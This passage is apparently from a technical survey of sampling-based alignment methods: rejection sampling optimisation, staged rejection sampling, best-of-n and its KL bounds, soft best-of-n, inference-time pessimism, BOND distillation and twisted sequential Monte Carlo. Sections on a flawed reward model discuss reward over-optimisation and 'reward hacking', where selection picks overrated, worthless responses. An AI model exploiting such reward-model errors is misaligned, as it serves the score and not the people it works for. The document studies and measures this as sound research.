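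Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) fits a reward model to human comparisons, draws responses from an approximation to π*, and uses the reward model to label pairs of them for DPO. To limit computation, it generates 64 candidates per prompt and keeps eight. It uses the highest reward among the remaining candidates in place of R. The sampler goes through the candidates, removes those it accepts, recomputes the maximum and repeats until it has eight. It always accepts the best remaining candidate, so it always reaches eight. As β approaches zero, it keeps the eight highest-scoring candidates.

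Liu and colleagues prove that the kept responses follow the Gibbs policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, their distribution can be far from that policy. Each candidate can enter the kept set only once, so when 8 of the 64 are kept, no kind of response can be more than 8 times as common there as under the reference. If A, B and C are three kinds of response, each with many wordings, then at β = 0.1, π* makes C 94 times as common as π0 does. The kept set would on average be about 25% A, 67% B and 8% C, while π* has 94% C. For 53% of prompts of this kind, no candidate is a C, so the sampler treats B as the best possible response.

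*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a variant with a fixed acceptance threshold, which returns an unfiltered reference response if it accepts nothing within its budget. With the exact threshold and 64 draws, the running example would need this fallback half the time. A lower threshold makes the fallback rarer but biases the samples, because the filter then accepts all the best responses at the same rate.

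Liu and colleagues experimented with a 770-million-parameter policy on Reddit summarisation and Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The table compares three sources of training pairs under the DPO loss. A language-model judge compared each policy's output with a reference text, and human raters picked the best of the three outputs.

| Training pairs | Summaries, model judge | Summaries, human choice | Dialogue, model judge | Dialogue, human choice |
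|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Unfiltered reference samples | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

According to the model judge, most of the gain on dialogue came from having the reward model label new responses, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a larger benefit from rejection sampling. But on summaries they also preferred ordinary DPO to training on unfiltered samples, contrary to the model judge, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Training on all 64 candidates, paired in a knockout tournament, reached 71.1% on summaries, and RSO did slightly better with an eighth of the responses. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

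The settings that worked best don't match the theory. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.5 in the sampler but β = 0.05 in the DPO loss, so the policy they trained towards was reweighted much more sharply than the one they sampled from. This may have worked better because samples from a sharp π* make poor comparisons. In the running example at β = 0.1, 88% of pairs drawn from π* consist of two C responses, and fewer than 1% include A. These pairs give almost no information about how far to lower the probability of A, the reference's most common response.

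### Lowering β step by step

Xiong and colleagues point out that with a fixed budget and a low acceptance rate, RSO's samples may approximate the target so poorly that the trained model does worse than ordinary DPO. Their multi-step method approaches the target through a series of easier ones:

1. Fit a reward model r to the human comparisons, and choose penalty strengths β1 > β2 > … > βN, where βN is the strength wanted in the end.
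2. At stage i, take as the target the Gibbs policy proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/βi).
3. Draw responses from the previous stage's model, or from π0 at the first stage, and filter them by rejection sampling.
4. Pair the kept responses and label each pair with the reward model.
5. Train πi on these pairs using DPO at strength βi.
6. Move to the next stage, and return πN after the last one.

The filter only has to make up the difference between two neighbouring targets. It keeps a response with probability

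exp((1/βi − 1/βi−1)(r(y) − R)),

where 1/β0 counts as zero. If the previous model is exactly the Gibbs policy for βi−1, the kept responses exactly follow the Gibbs policy for βi.

Xiong and colleagues claim that the acceptance rate at every stage exceeds exp(−1), or about 0.367, if the number of stages is ⌊gap/β⌋ + 1. In the running example gap/β is 4.54, so the rule gives five stages. The results below assume that the steps in 1/β are equal and that each stage learns its target perfectly.

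| Stage | β | Acceptance rate | Draws per kept response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 6.1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.234 | 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.432 | 2.3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.715 | 1.4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.891 | 1.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 |

The acceptance rates of the first two stages are well below 0.367, so the claim is false as stated. The derivation divides the gap equally among the stages, which gives the geometric mean of their rates, here 0.403. But each stage's model produces better responses than the last, which makes equal steps in 1/β easier, so the rates rise from stage to stage and the first is always the lowest.

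For rewards between 0 and 1, the claim is easy to fix by raising 1/β by at most 1 at each stage. The filter then keeps even the worst response with probability at least exp(−1). This takes ten stages at β = 0.1. In the example, the lowest acceptance rate becomes 0.396, but the total number of draws rises from about 15 to 17. A developer could instead choose each β by estimating the acceptance rate from a few samples. Five stages that each accept 40% of responses would need about 12 draws.

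### Where the saving comes from

The product of the five acceptance rates is 0.0106, the same as the rate for a single step, so a response from π0 would have a one-in-94 chance of passing all five filters in a row. The two rates are equal for any sequence of β values, because the stage rates always multiply to exp(−R/β) Z. The staged method needs only about 15 draws because it trains a model after each filter. That model can generate as many responses as the next stage needs, so the numbers of draws per stage add instead of multiplying. For stages with equal acceptance rates, the lowest possible total is about e log C draws, where C is the coverage coefficient, compared with C draws in a single step.

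This calculation assumes perfect learning. How errors carry forward depends on the training method. Suppose each stage imitates its kept responses by supervised learning, and each time the model gives C half the weight it should have relative to A and B. The errors multiply, so after five stages C has a probability of 33% instead of 94%. DPO with π0 as its reference can restore the right ratio as long as C still appears in the pairs, because its optimum depends on the labels and not on how often each response appears. If a stage's model stops producing C altogether, later filters can't select it.

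A stage can also have a high acceptance rate without making any progress. In the earlier hidden-response problem, the good response has a probability of one in a million. With ten equal stages at β = 0.1, the first stage accepts 37% of its draws, but a set of 50,000 kept responses has only a 13% chance of containing a good one. The model therefore usually has no good response to learn from, and the next stage starts from the same place. Staging reduces the number of draws needed when good responses are uncommon but still appear in the first batch.

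Xiong and colleagues argue that the extra stages add no computational overhead, since developers try several values of β anyway and the method produces a model for each. This is partly right, but the stages must run one after another, while a developer can run an ordinary search over β in parallel.

### The experiment of 2024

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on Open-LLaMA-3B, with β = 0.1 as the final penalty. A reward model, UltraRM-13B, replaced human annotators. It labelled 77,000 pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and supplied the "gold" reward for evaluation. DPO trained directly on these pairs. RSO and the staged method could use the gold labels only through a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of the pairs and collected 52,000 new gold labels over its three rounds, so it used the same total number of labels.

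The May 2024 revision of the paper gives the same gold rewards as the February version, all relative to the initial model's reward. The unfamiliar prompts come from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The GPT-4 score is the share of wins against DPO on familiar prompts, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Method | Gold reward, familiar prompts | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO | Mean output length |
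|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53% | 275 |
| Staged rejection sampling | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% | 240 |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% | 263 |

The staged method improved on RSO by 0.34 on familiar prompts and 0.52 on unfamiliar ones. It also achieved a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence from the reference. DPO had an advantage in this comparison because Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward model to choose its best checkpoint.

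Length doesn't explain the staged method's lead, even though reward models often favour long answers, because its responses were about as long as DPO's and shorter than RSO's. Length may explain part of the hybrid method's gain, since its mean response length grew from 161 in the first round to 263 in the third. Length also affected the results of a larger experiment, which applied online DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model. After three rounds, the model won 30.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, but 24.2% once the benchmark corrected for length.

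The GPT-4 results in the table rest on 100 prompts. The staged method won 37 comparisons with DPO, lost 24 and tied 39, so its score of 57% has a standard error of about 4 points. That is too imprecise to separate it from RSO, and GPT-4 never compared the two directly. On unfamiliar prompts the staged method did better, with 35 wins and 14 losses. (The hybrid method's counts on those prompts are identical to RSO's and imply a score of 52%, although the summary table gives 59%, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

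It is less clear that the staged filtering caused the improvement. The experiment had three stages, with β at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and kept two of eight candidates at each. The last stage accounts for two-thirds of the total increase in 1/β. Under the algorithm as written, a response with a reward one unit below the best would pass the last filter with probability 0.0013. But Xiong and colleagues found that a larger coefficient in the sampler worked better, and they used 3 for the staged method, which raises that probability to 0.72. The sampler therefore filtered far less than the theory requires. They also labelled the response with the higher reward as the winner, without using the size of the difference. As with unanimous human labels, DPO then has no finite optimum at any β, and the trained model need not approach the stage's target.

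Without the rejection step, the method is three rounds of DPO on responses from successively newer models, labelled by a fixed reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that newer responses alone account for much of the gap between offline and online DPO. A run with the same three stages and no filter would have shown how much the rejection step contributes, but the comparison did not include one.

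### Staged reweighting in later work

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) trains language models in stages on automatically checked answers. It uses weighted supervised learning instead of a filter, and each round's model becomes the reference for the next, as in REBEL. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 therefore pass through the same Gibbs policies as ten equal stages of rejection sampling that end at β = 0.1. The number of rounds has to be whole, so the final reweighting can be off by half a round. The paper recommends iteration when the reference's coverage is "weak but not absent", which agrees with the hidden-response calculation. However, because the reference changes, errors in one round multiply into the next.

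*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical support for the value of learning between batches. The paper analyses online DPO with β fixed. If the batches are large enough, every update improves the policy's coverage of π*, which makes the next batch more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. To reach error ε, the total number of comparisons grows like C log(1/ε), where C is a coverage coefficient for the features that the policies use. In the worst case, a learner with pairs from π0 alone needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 5 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

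The factor C remains in both, because the first batch still comes from π0 and must be large enough to contain useful information. Kim and colleagues assume policies that are linear in known features, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They show that a carefully designed sampling distribution can remove the dependence on coverage and let the method converge in two rounds, but they don't study whether a falling β would allow a smaller first batch.

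Much of the other recent work on gradual reweighting concerns diffusion models and the related flow models. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) trains masked diffusion models, which generate a sequence by filling in hidden tokens. It fine-tunes the model through small increases in 1/β because reweighting samples in one step gives high-variance weights and causes mode collapse. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar method for flow models. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) splits exp(r/β) into N equal factors. In a test on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a linear reward, where the exact answer is available, it recovers the correct distribution for N between 20 and 200. Running time grows in proportion to N, and the paper leaves open how to choose N.

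*SIFR* (2026) also reports that flow models collapse when training repeatedly alternates between generating samples and fitting them with weights that rise with reward. Each round concentrates the distribution further, and without a fixed endpoint it approaches one containing only the highest-reward outputs. The paper adds that positive weights give the model no direct signal to avoid bad samples. Xiong and colleagues' method is less prone to both problems, because its schedule stops at a chosen β and DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one.

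Physicists and statisticians use a version that can correct for errors in the learned model. In sequential tempering, which *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) reviews, a generative model learns the distribution at each level and proposes samples for the next. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects each proposal by comparing its probability under the exact target with its probability under the model. An imperfect model slows the sampler, but with enough steps the samples still follow the target.

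The same test is possible for a language model, because the ratio π0(y) exp(r(y)/βi)/πi−1(y) is easy to compute for any response, up to a constant that cancels. But errors in the previous model's log-probabilities add up over a long response. If they are off by 0.3 nats per token, independently across 200 tokens, the error for the whole response is typically about 4 nats, or a factor of 70, and the test would reject most proposals.

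## Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't require developers to know the highest possible reward, as rejection sampling does, or to train a model for each β, as the staged version of rejection sampling also does. Developers can apply it to any model they can sample from, but they have to generate n responses for every answer.

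The output distribution has a simple form if no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a response from π0 scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. The best draw is y when the first event happens without the second, so

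π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In the three-response example with n = 4, A has probability 0.9^4 ≈ 0.656, B has 0.99^4 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.304, and C has 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039. Expected reward rises from 0.055 to 0.192.

### Distance from the reference

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference as log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula is right when every single response is very unlikely. In that case π_n(y) ≈ n F(y)^(n−1) π0(y), and F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 when y comes from π0, so the divergence is

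∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n, with u running from 0 to 1.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. For the three responses at n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true divergence is 0.22. Beirami and colleagues use a simpler case with two equally likely outcomes, where the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

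They also show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, which is plausible for long answers but not for multiple choice. When n²δ is too large, an estimator that uses the reference probability of the chosen response is more accurate. In the running example at n = 4, this estimator averages 0.29.

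*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to rewards with ties. Any reward can be written as a non-decreasing function of an exponential random variable, and applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Since the formula gives the exact divergence for exponentials, it is an upper bound for all other rewards. Ties can make the bound loose even for long responses. If an answer checker gives 1 or 0 and the reference is correct 5% of the time, the divergence can't exceed log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, however many ways there are to word a correct answer.

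### A Gibbs policy for ranks

When single responses are rare, the distribution can be rewritten as

π_n(y) ≈ n π0(y) exp((n − 1) log F(y)).

The best-of-n policy is the Gibbs policy for the reward log F(y) at β = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result, along with an exact correction for repeated responses. Best-of-n therefore solves a KL-regularised problem exactly, but with log F(y), the logarithm of a response's percentile, in place of its reward. Moving a response from the 10th to the 20th percentile counts as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so the method does more to avoid bad responses than to find outstanding ones.

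Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the rewards. If B's learned reward were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the Gibbs policy π* at β = 0.1 would give B a probability of 77% and C 23%, but best-of-n would not change.

With the original rewards, best-of-n needs about 279 draws to produce C as often as π* does at β = 0.1. At that n, its penalised value is within 0.001 of the optimum. Rejection sampling needed only 94 draws on average because it can stop early. If best-of-n stopped as soon as C appeared, it would also average 94 draws, but like rejection sampling it would then require knowing that no better response exists.

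The match is this close only because π* puts nearly all its probability on C. At β = 0.25, π* instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Best-of-30 also produces C with probability 0.26, but it produces A with probability only 0.04. The penalised objective is highest at n = 7, where it is 0.154, compared with 0.187 for π*.

Best-of-n and the Gibbs policy agree in one limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) lets n grow exponentially with the length of the response and finds the limit of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the Gibbs policy, divided by length, which is zero when β matches the growth rate of n. But at a rate of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response already requires e^10 ≈ 22,000 samples, and the divergence over the whole response can still be large when the divergence per token vanishes.

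Mroueh gives a bound for finite n, with n = exp(KL(π* || π0)). For rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, the bound is at least about 1,860 nats, so it is uninformative. In the running example, this formula gives n = 68. Choosing the best of 68 samples produces C half the time and leaves a divergence of 0.78 nats from π*.

Best-of-n is a much better approximation when the goal is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a policy's response beats the reference's. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is at most n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, and that it reaches this limit when ties are negligible. For n = 4, its KL divergence from the reference is then 0.636 nats, while the smallest divergence that allows an 80% win rate is 0.617 nats.

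That policy weights responses by the exponential of their percentile. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, come still closer to it by drawing a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Averaging the powers of F with Poisson weights gives the density ratio

(1 + μF) exp(μ(F − 1)),

which is nearly exponential in F. With uniformly distributed rewards, this scheme (Best-of-Poisson) needs at most 0.007 nats more than the Gibbs policy with the same expected reward. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because any continuous reward can be converted to its percentile. The conversion does change the target, however. What the method approximates is the Gibbs policy for the percentile, which can be far from the one for the original reward.

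### A ceiling on the reward gain

Experiments with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n have found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh proves that this is a ceiling for any policy if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under π0. This means that, for some σ and every number t,

log E[exp(t(r − mean))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

The bound follows from the exact solution. No policy has a penalised reward above β log Z, and the tail condition makes β log Z at most the reference mean plus σ²/(2β). The gain in expected reward over the reference is therefore at most β KL(π || π0) + σ²/(2β), for every β. The best choice of β gives

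gain ≤ σ √(2 KL(π || π0)).

For best-of-n, we can use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence. The upper bound on the reward gain is then 2.7 standard deviations at n = 100 and 4.1 at n = 10,000. If rewards are normally distributed, the actual gains are about 2.5 and 3.9 standard deviations, so taking a hundred times as many samples adds less than 1.5 standard deviations.

No algorithm can exceed this bound, but the bound can be higher when the reward has heavier tails under the reference policy. With sub-gamma tails, which fall off more slowly than Gaussian ones, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

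Mroueh also studies how much of the gain in learned reward carries over to the true reward. If the two rewards never differ by more than ε, the true gain under best-of-n is within 2ε of the learned gain at every n. This guarantee doesn't cover the harmful case, where a worthless response C has a learned reward of 1, because ε is then 1. For the Gibbs policy, Mroueh instead assumes that the learned reward overestimates quality in proportion to the KL divergence. The bound on the true gain then has the form σ√(2 KL) − δ KL, although the second KL is that of the Gibbs policy for the true reward. The bound resembles the rise and fall of the gold reward in experiments, but the fall follows directly from the assumed overestimation.

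### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. It draws n responses from π0 and returns response i with probability

exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(y_j)/β), summed over the n responses.

Dividing the denominator by n gives the sample estimate of Z, so the method is a version of the Gibbs policy with an estimated normaliser. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

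*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that it converges to π* at a rate of 1/n. Writing π_soft for its output distribution, the bound is

KL(π* || π_soft) ≤ log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference, divided by Z². The paper also shows that no faster rate is possible in general. In the running example, V is about 7 at β = 0.25, so 64 samples bring the divergence down to about 0.10 nats. Ordinary best-of-n stays above 0.16 at every n.

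A weaker penalty requires more samples. At β = 0.1, V is about 87, and guaranteeing a result within 0.1 nats of π* takes about 830 samples. Someone who knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would need 55,000 for the same guarantee. At n = 279, the soft version returns C about 87% of the time, compared with 94% for both ordinary best-of-n and π*, so ordinary best-of-n is closer to π* here. The soft version can miss C either by never drawing it or by drawing it and then choosing another sample.

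### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose again that C is worthless but has a learned reward of 1. Under best-of-n, the true expected reward rises from 0.045 to 0.353 at n = 25, then falls to 0.030 at n = 279. The highest of many noisy estimates is probably an overestimate, and more so as the number of estimates grows. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The same pattern appears with real reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a small open reward model to choose among them. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

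As n grows, the expected true reward can change direction more than once, so a simple search may not find the best n. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it changes direction at most once, but the theorem as printed covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the reference produces responses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and the reward model ranks them in that order, with D best. If their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, the expected true reward rises to 0.38 at n = 28, falls to 0.25 near n = 177 and then climbs towards 1. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward, as a function of the learned reward, itself changes direction at most once.

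HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, searches for the turning point using samples with both learned and true rewards, so it needs some trustworthy labels. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each n from logged data without access to the model's probabilities. One of its selection rules picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over the reference, which protects against choosing an n that performs worse than the reference.

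Softening the choice also helps somewhat. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots from images and instructions. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates, moderate softening raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single temperature was best for every type of error in the scores.

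### Pessimism at inference time

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses how far best-of-n can fall short when the reward model has mean squared error ε² on reference responses. As before, C′ is the average of π′/π0 under a comparison policy π′. For rewards between 0 and 1, and up to constants and logarithms, best-of-n loses at most

C′/n + √(n ε²)

in expected true reward relative to π′. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response. The second is the risk of choosing an overrated one. It grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the reference, which magnifies rare errors.

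The best n balances the two terms and gives a loss of order (C′ε²)^(1/3). No algorithm can guarantee a loss below order √(C′ε²). At C′ = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are about 0.10 and 0.03. The paper proves that best-of-n can't match this lower bound in general, because n controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to errors, but that it can when the largest ratio π′/π0 is also small.

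The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles. It applies the chi-squared penalty during sampling, with no training:

1. Draw n responses from π0 and score them.
2. Find the number λ for which max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) averages one over these responses.
3. Draw responses again, accept each with probability proportional to this weight, and return the first one accepted.

The weight rises only linearly with the reward, so the method needs on the order of 1/β draws, whereas rejection sampling from the Gibbs policy needs on the order of exp(1/β) in the worst case. With a suitable β, the loss is of the optimal order √(C′ε²), and for any fixed β the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. As with χPO, the right β depends on quantities that developers rarely know.

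The table compares three methods in the running example, each at the setting that does best if C is worthless.

| | Gibbs policy, β = 0.22 | Best of 25 | Pessimism, β = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.339 | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.322 | 0.706 | 0.818 |
| C | 0.339 | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| Expected reward if C is good | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| Expected reward if C is worthless | 0.161 | 0.353 | 0.409 |

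Pessimism does best in both cases, but best-of-n does almost as well, and much better than the Gibbs policy. Best-of-n does well here because it ignores the size of the rewards, so it isn't affected by how far C's reward exceeds B's.

In experiments with Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 samples, pessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model. With the weakest reward model, on grade-school mathematics, best-of-n fell 5.6% below the accuracy of a single sample, while pessimism stayed 0.9% above it. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because pessimism used the best β for each case, while best-of-n used all 8,192 samples rather than a tuned number. According to the paper, answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, a case where its theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n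 is nearly optimal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the original analysis uses the wrong measure of performance. Because human preference data contain only comparisons, Sriraman and Block measure policies by win rate and reward models by how often they order two reference responses incorrectly. On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a variant they propose. Their variant penalises only the probability that a policy places on responses above a fixed multiple of their reference probability, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. They agree that ordinary best-of-n still over-optimises when n is too large. Both analyses can be right, and the choice between them depends on whether the size of an improvement matters or only its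 direction. For a chat model the size may often not matter, but under win rate a rare and very harmful response counts as only one lost comparison.

Yu and colleagues object that the chi-squared penalty treats all unusual responses alike, including the good ones, so they lower the score of each response separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then use its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a new response is. Subtracting a multiple of this error raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward and the penalty together gave 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response gave 22.1%. The reward model seems to have made selection worse on those tasks, so part of the benefit probably comes from relying on it less.

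The right degree of caution may also vary by prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the upper tail of the rewards for each prompt. Their method behaves more like soft best-of-n when high scores are rare, and more like the chi-squared rule when many responses score near the maximum. They report better results than either fixed rule across mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tasks.

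### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n samples for every answer. Best-of-n distillation (BOND), which Sessa and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, moves this extra sampling into training so that the final model needs only one sample per answer. It minimises a weighted sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and π_n. Minimising KL(π_n || π) amounts to supervised training on the winners of best-of-n. Minimising KL(π || π_n) gives a policy gradient with log F(y) as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the penalty strength. On news summarisation with n = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences, whereas training on either one alone did worse on the other.

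The policy gradient requires F(y), which BOND estimates by comparing y with a few reference samples (16 in that experiment). Sixteen samples are too few to separate very good responses from good ones. In the running example, 85% of sets of 16 contain no C, and B then appears to be at the top of the distribution, as C does. The error matters more as n grows because π_n raises F to the power n − 1.

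Sessa and colleagues avoid large n by repeating the process. The best of two samples from a best-of-two policy is distributed like the best of four samples from the original, and eight perfect rounds with n = 2 give best-of-256. In the running example, this policy produces C 92% of the time. As with staged rejection sampling, the numbers of draws in each round add instead of multiplying. But the reference policy changes every round, as in REBEL, so nothing keeps the policy near π0, and developers have to decide when to stop.

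Other methods keep best-of-n at deployment and train the model to be a good source of candidates. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as applying the loss to the distribution that best-of-n produces from the trained model, instead of to the model's own distribution. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) shows that this gives each sample a weight of nF^(n−1), where F is the share of responses it beats. For n = 8, a median response has a weight of 0.06 and one at the 90th percentile has 3.8. The model therefore learns almost entirely from its best attempts and is penalised little for failures. The paper accepts that the model may become less coherent on average, so a user who draws only one response could be worse off.

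That trade-off is not inevitable. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) trains a policy for best-of-n performance with a method called TEA and compares the rewards of its individual samples with those from the base model and from GRPO. The whole distribution of rewards shifted upwards, including its upper tail. But these rewards are scores from a reward model, and training for the highest of many scores directly rewards the policy for producing the responses that the reward model overrates most.

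## Guiding generation token by token with a value estimate

Rejection sampling and best-of-n score only complete responses, so they generate many responses in full that went wrong in the first sentence. A sampler that estimates how promising each prefix is can drop such responses early. Ideally it would use W(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations of the prefix s, but W(s) is intractable. Practical methods use an estimate V(s) instead, known in the sampling literature as a twist function. V is on the same exponential scale as W, so β log V(s) is a value in units of reward.

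Developers usually train a network to produce V, but *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that they can also design it by hand, for example by rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of the grammatical construction they want.

The simplest use of V is to generate one response, drawing each token with probability proportional to π0(a|s) V(sa). This requires a value for every candidate token. Some networks output all these values in a single pass. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) instead scores only the k tokens that are most likely under the reference model, which gives every other token probability zero.

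### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates several responses in parallel and repeatedly moves computation to the better ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced learned twist functions to identify the better ones.

1. Start with N empty responses, called particles.
2. Extend each particle s by one token a, drawn from a proposal distribution q(a|s). The proposal can be the reference model or the guided distribution above.
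3. Give each particle the weight (π0(a|s)/q(a|s)) × (V(sa)/V(s)).
4. Resample by drawing N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising prefixes are likely to appear several times and poor ones to disappear.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the last token, use the true exp(r(y)/β) in place of V(sa), and return one response in proportion to the final weights.

When the proposal is the reference model, the weight is the ratio of successive value estimates. Without resampling, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the ratios multiply to exp(r(y)/β) up to a constant and SMC becomes soft best-of-n. With resampling, they also cancel if N is large. Errors in V therefore affect how many particles the sampler needs, but not the distribution it approaches as N grows.

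Because resampling adds noise, many implementations resample only when a few particles hold most of the weight. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) measures this concentration with the effective number of particles, (Σw)²/Σw², which is N when all N particles have equal weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight.

### A two-token example

In the earlier case where responses A and C begin with the same word and B begins with another, at β = 0.1, the exact values are W = 243 after the shared word and W = 148 after B's first word. With these values, the guided sampler chooses the shared word 94.3% of the time and, after that word, C's ending 99.6% of the time. It therefore samples exactly from π*, and one particle is enough.

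Suppose that V after the shared word is 24.3, which is ten times too low. In units of reward, the error is only β log 10 ≈ 0.23. A single guided response then begins with the shared word 62% of the time. The divergence KL(π || π*) is 0.45 nats, which lowers the penalised reward by 0.045.

With several particles, the second step corrects some of the error. Particles that began with the shared word are ten times better than V predicted, so they get ten times the weight of those that began with B's word. The table assumes guided proposals, exact rewards at the second step, and no resampling after the first step, when all weights are equal.

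| | π* | 1 particle | 2 particles | 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.057 | 0.377 | 0.184 | 0.093 |
| C | 0.939 | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.904 |

The choice of proposal greatly affects the result. If the particles draw their tokens from the reference model, only one in 91 continuations of the shared word leads to C. Even with the exact W, a run with 64 particles would miss C about half the time, which is no better than drawing 64 complete responses. A value estimate helps a reference-model proposal only when good responses can be identified from their prefixes, and in this example A and C differ only in the last word.

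### Training the estimate

The most direct method is regression on final outcomes. It generates complete responses from π0, cuts them off at various points, and trains V(s) to predict exp(r(y)/β) by squared error. The prediction that minimises this error is the average, W(s). For binary outcomes, FUDGE trains a classifier to predict the outcome from the prefix. Outcome regression needs no value estimates for later prefixes, but its targets are very noisy when β is small. After the shared word in the example, 90 of every 91 targets are 1 and the other is about 22,000, so estimating their average to within 10% takes about 8,900 continuations.

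Soft Bellman regression uses the recursion that W obeys, in which the value of a prefix is the reference average of the values one token later. It minimises the squared difference between log V(s) and

log Σ π0(a|s) V(sa), summed over the vocabulary,

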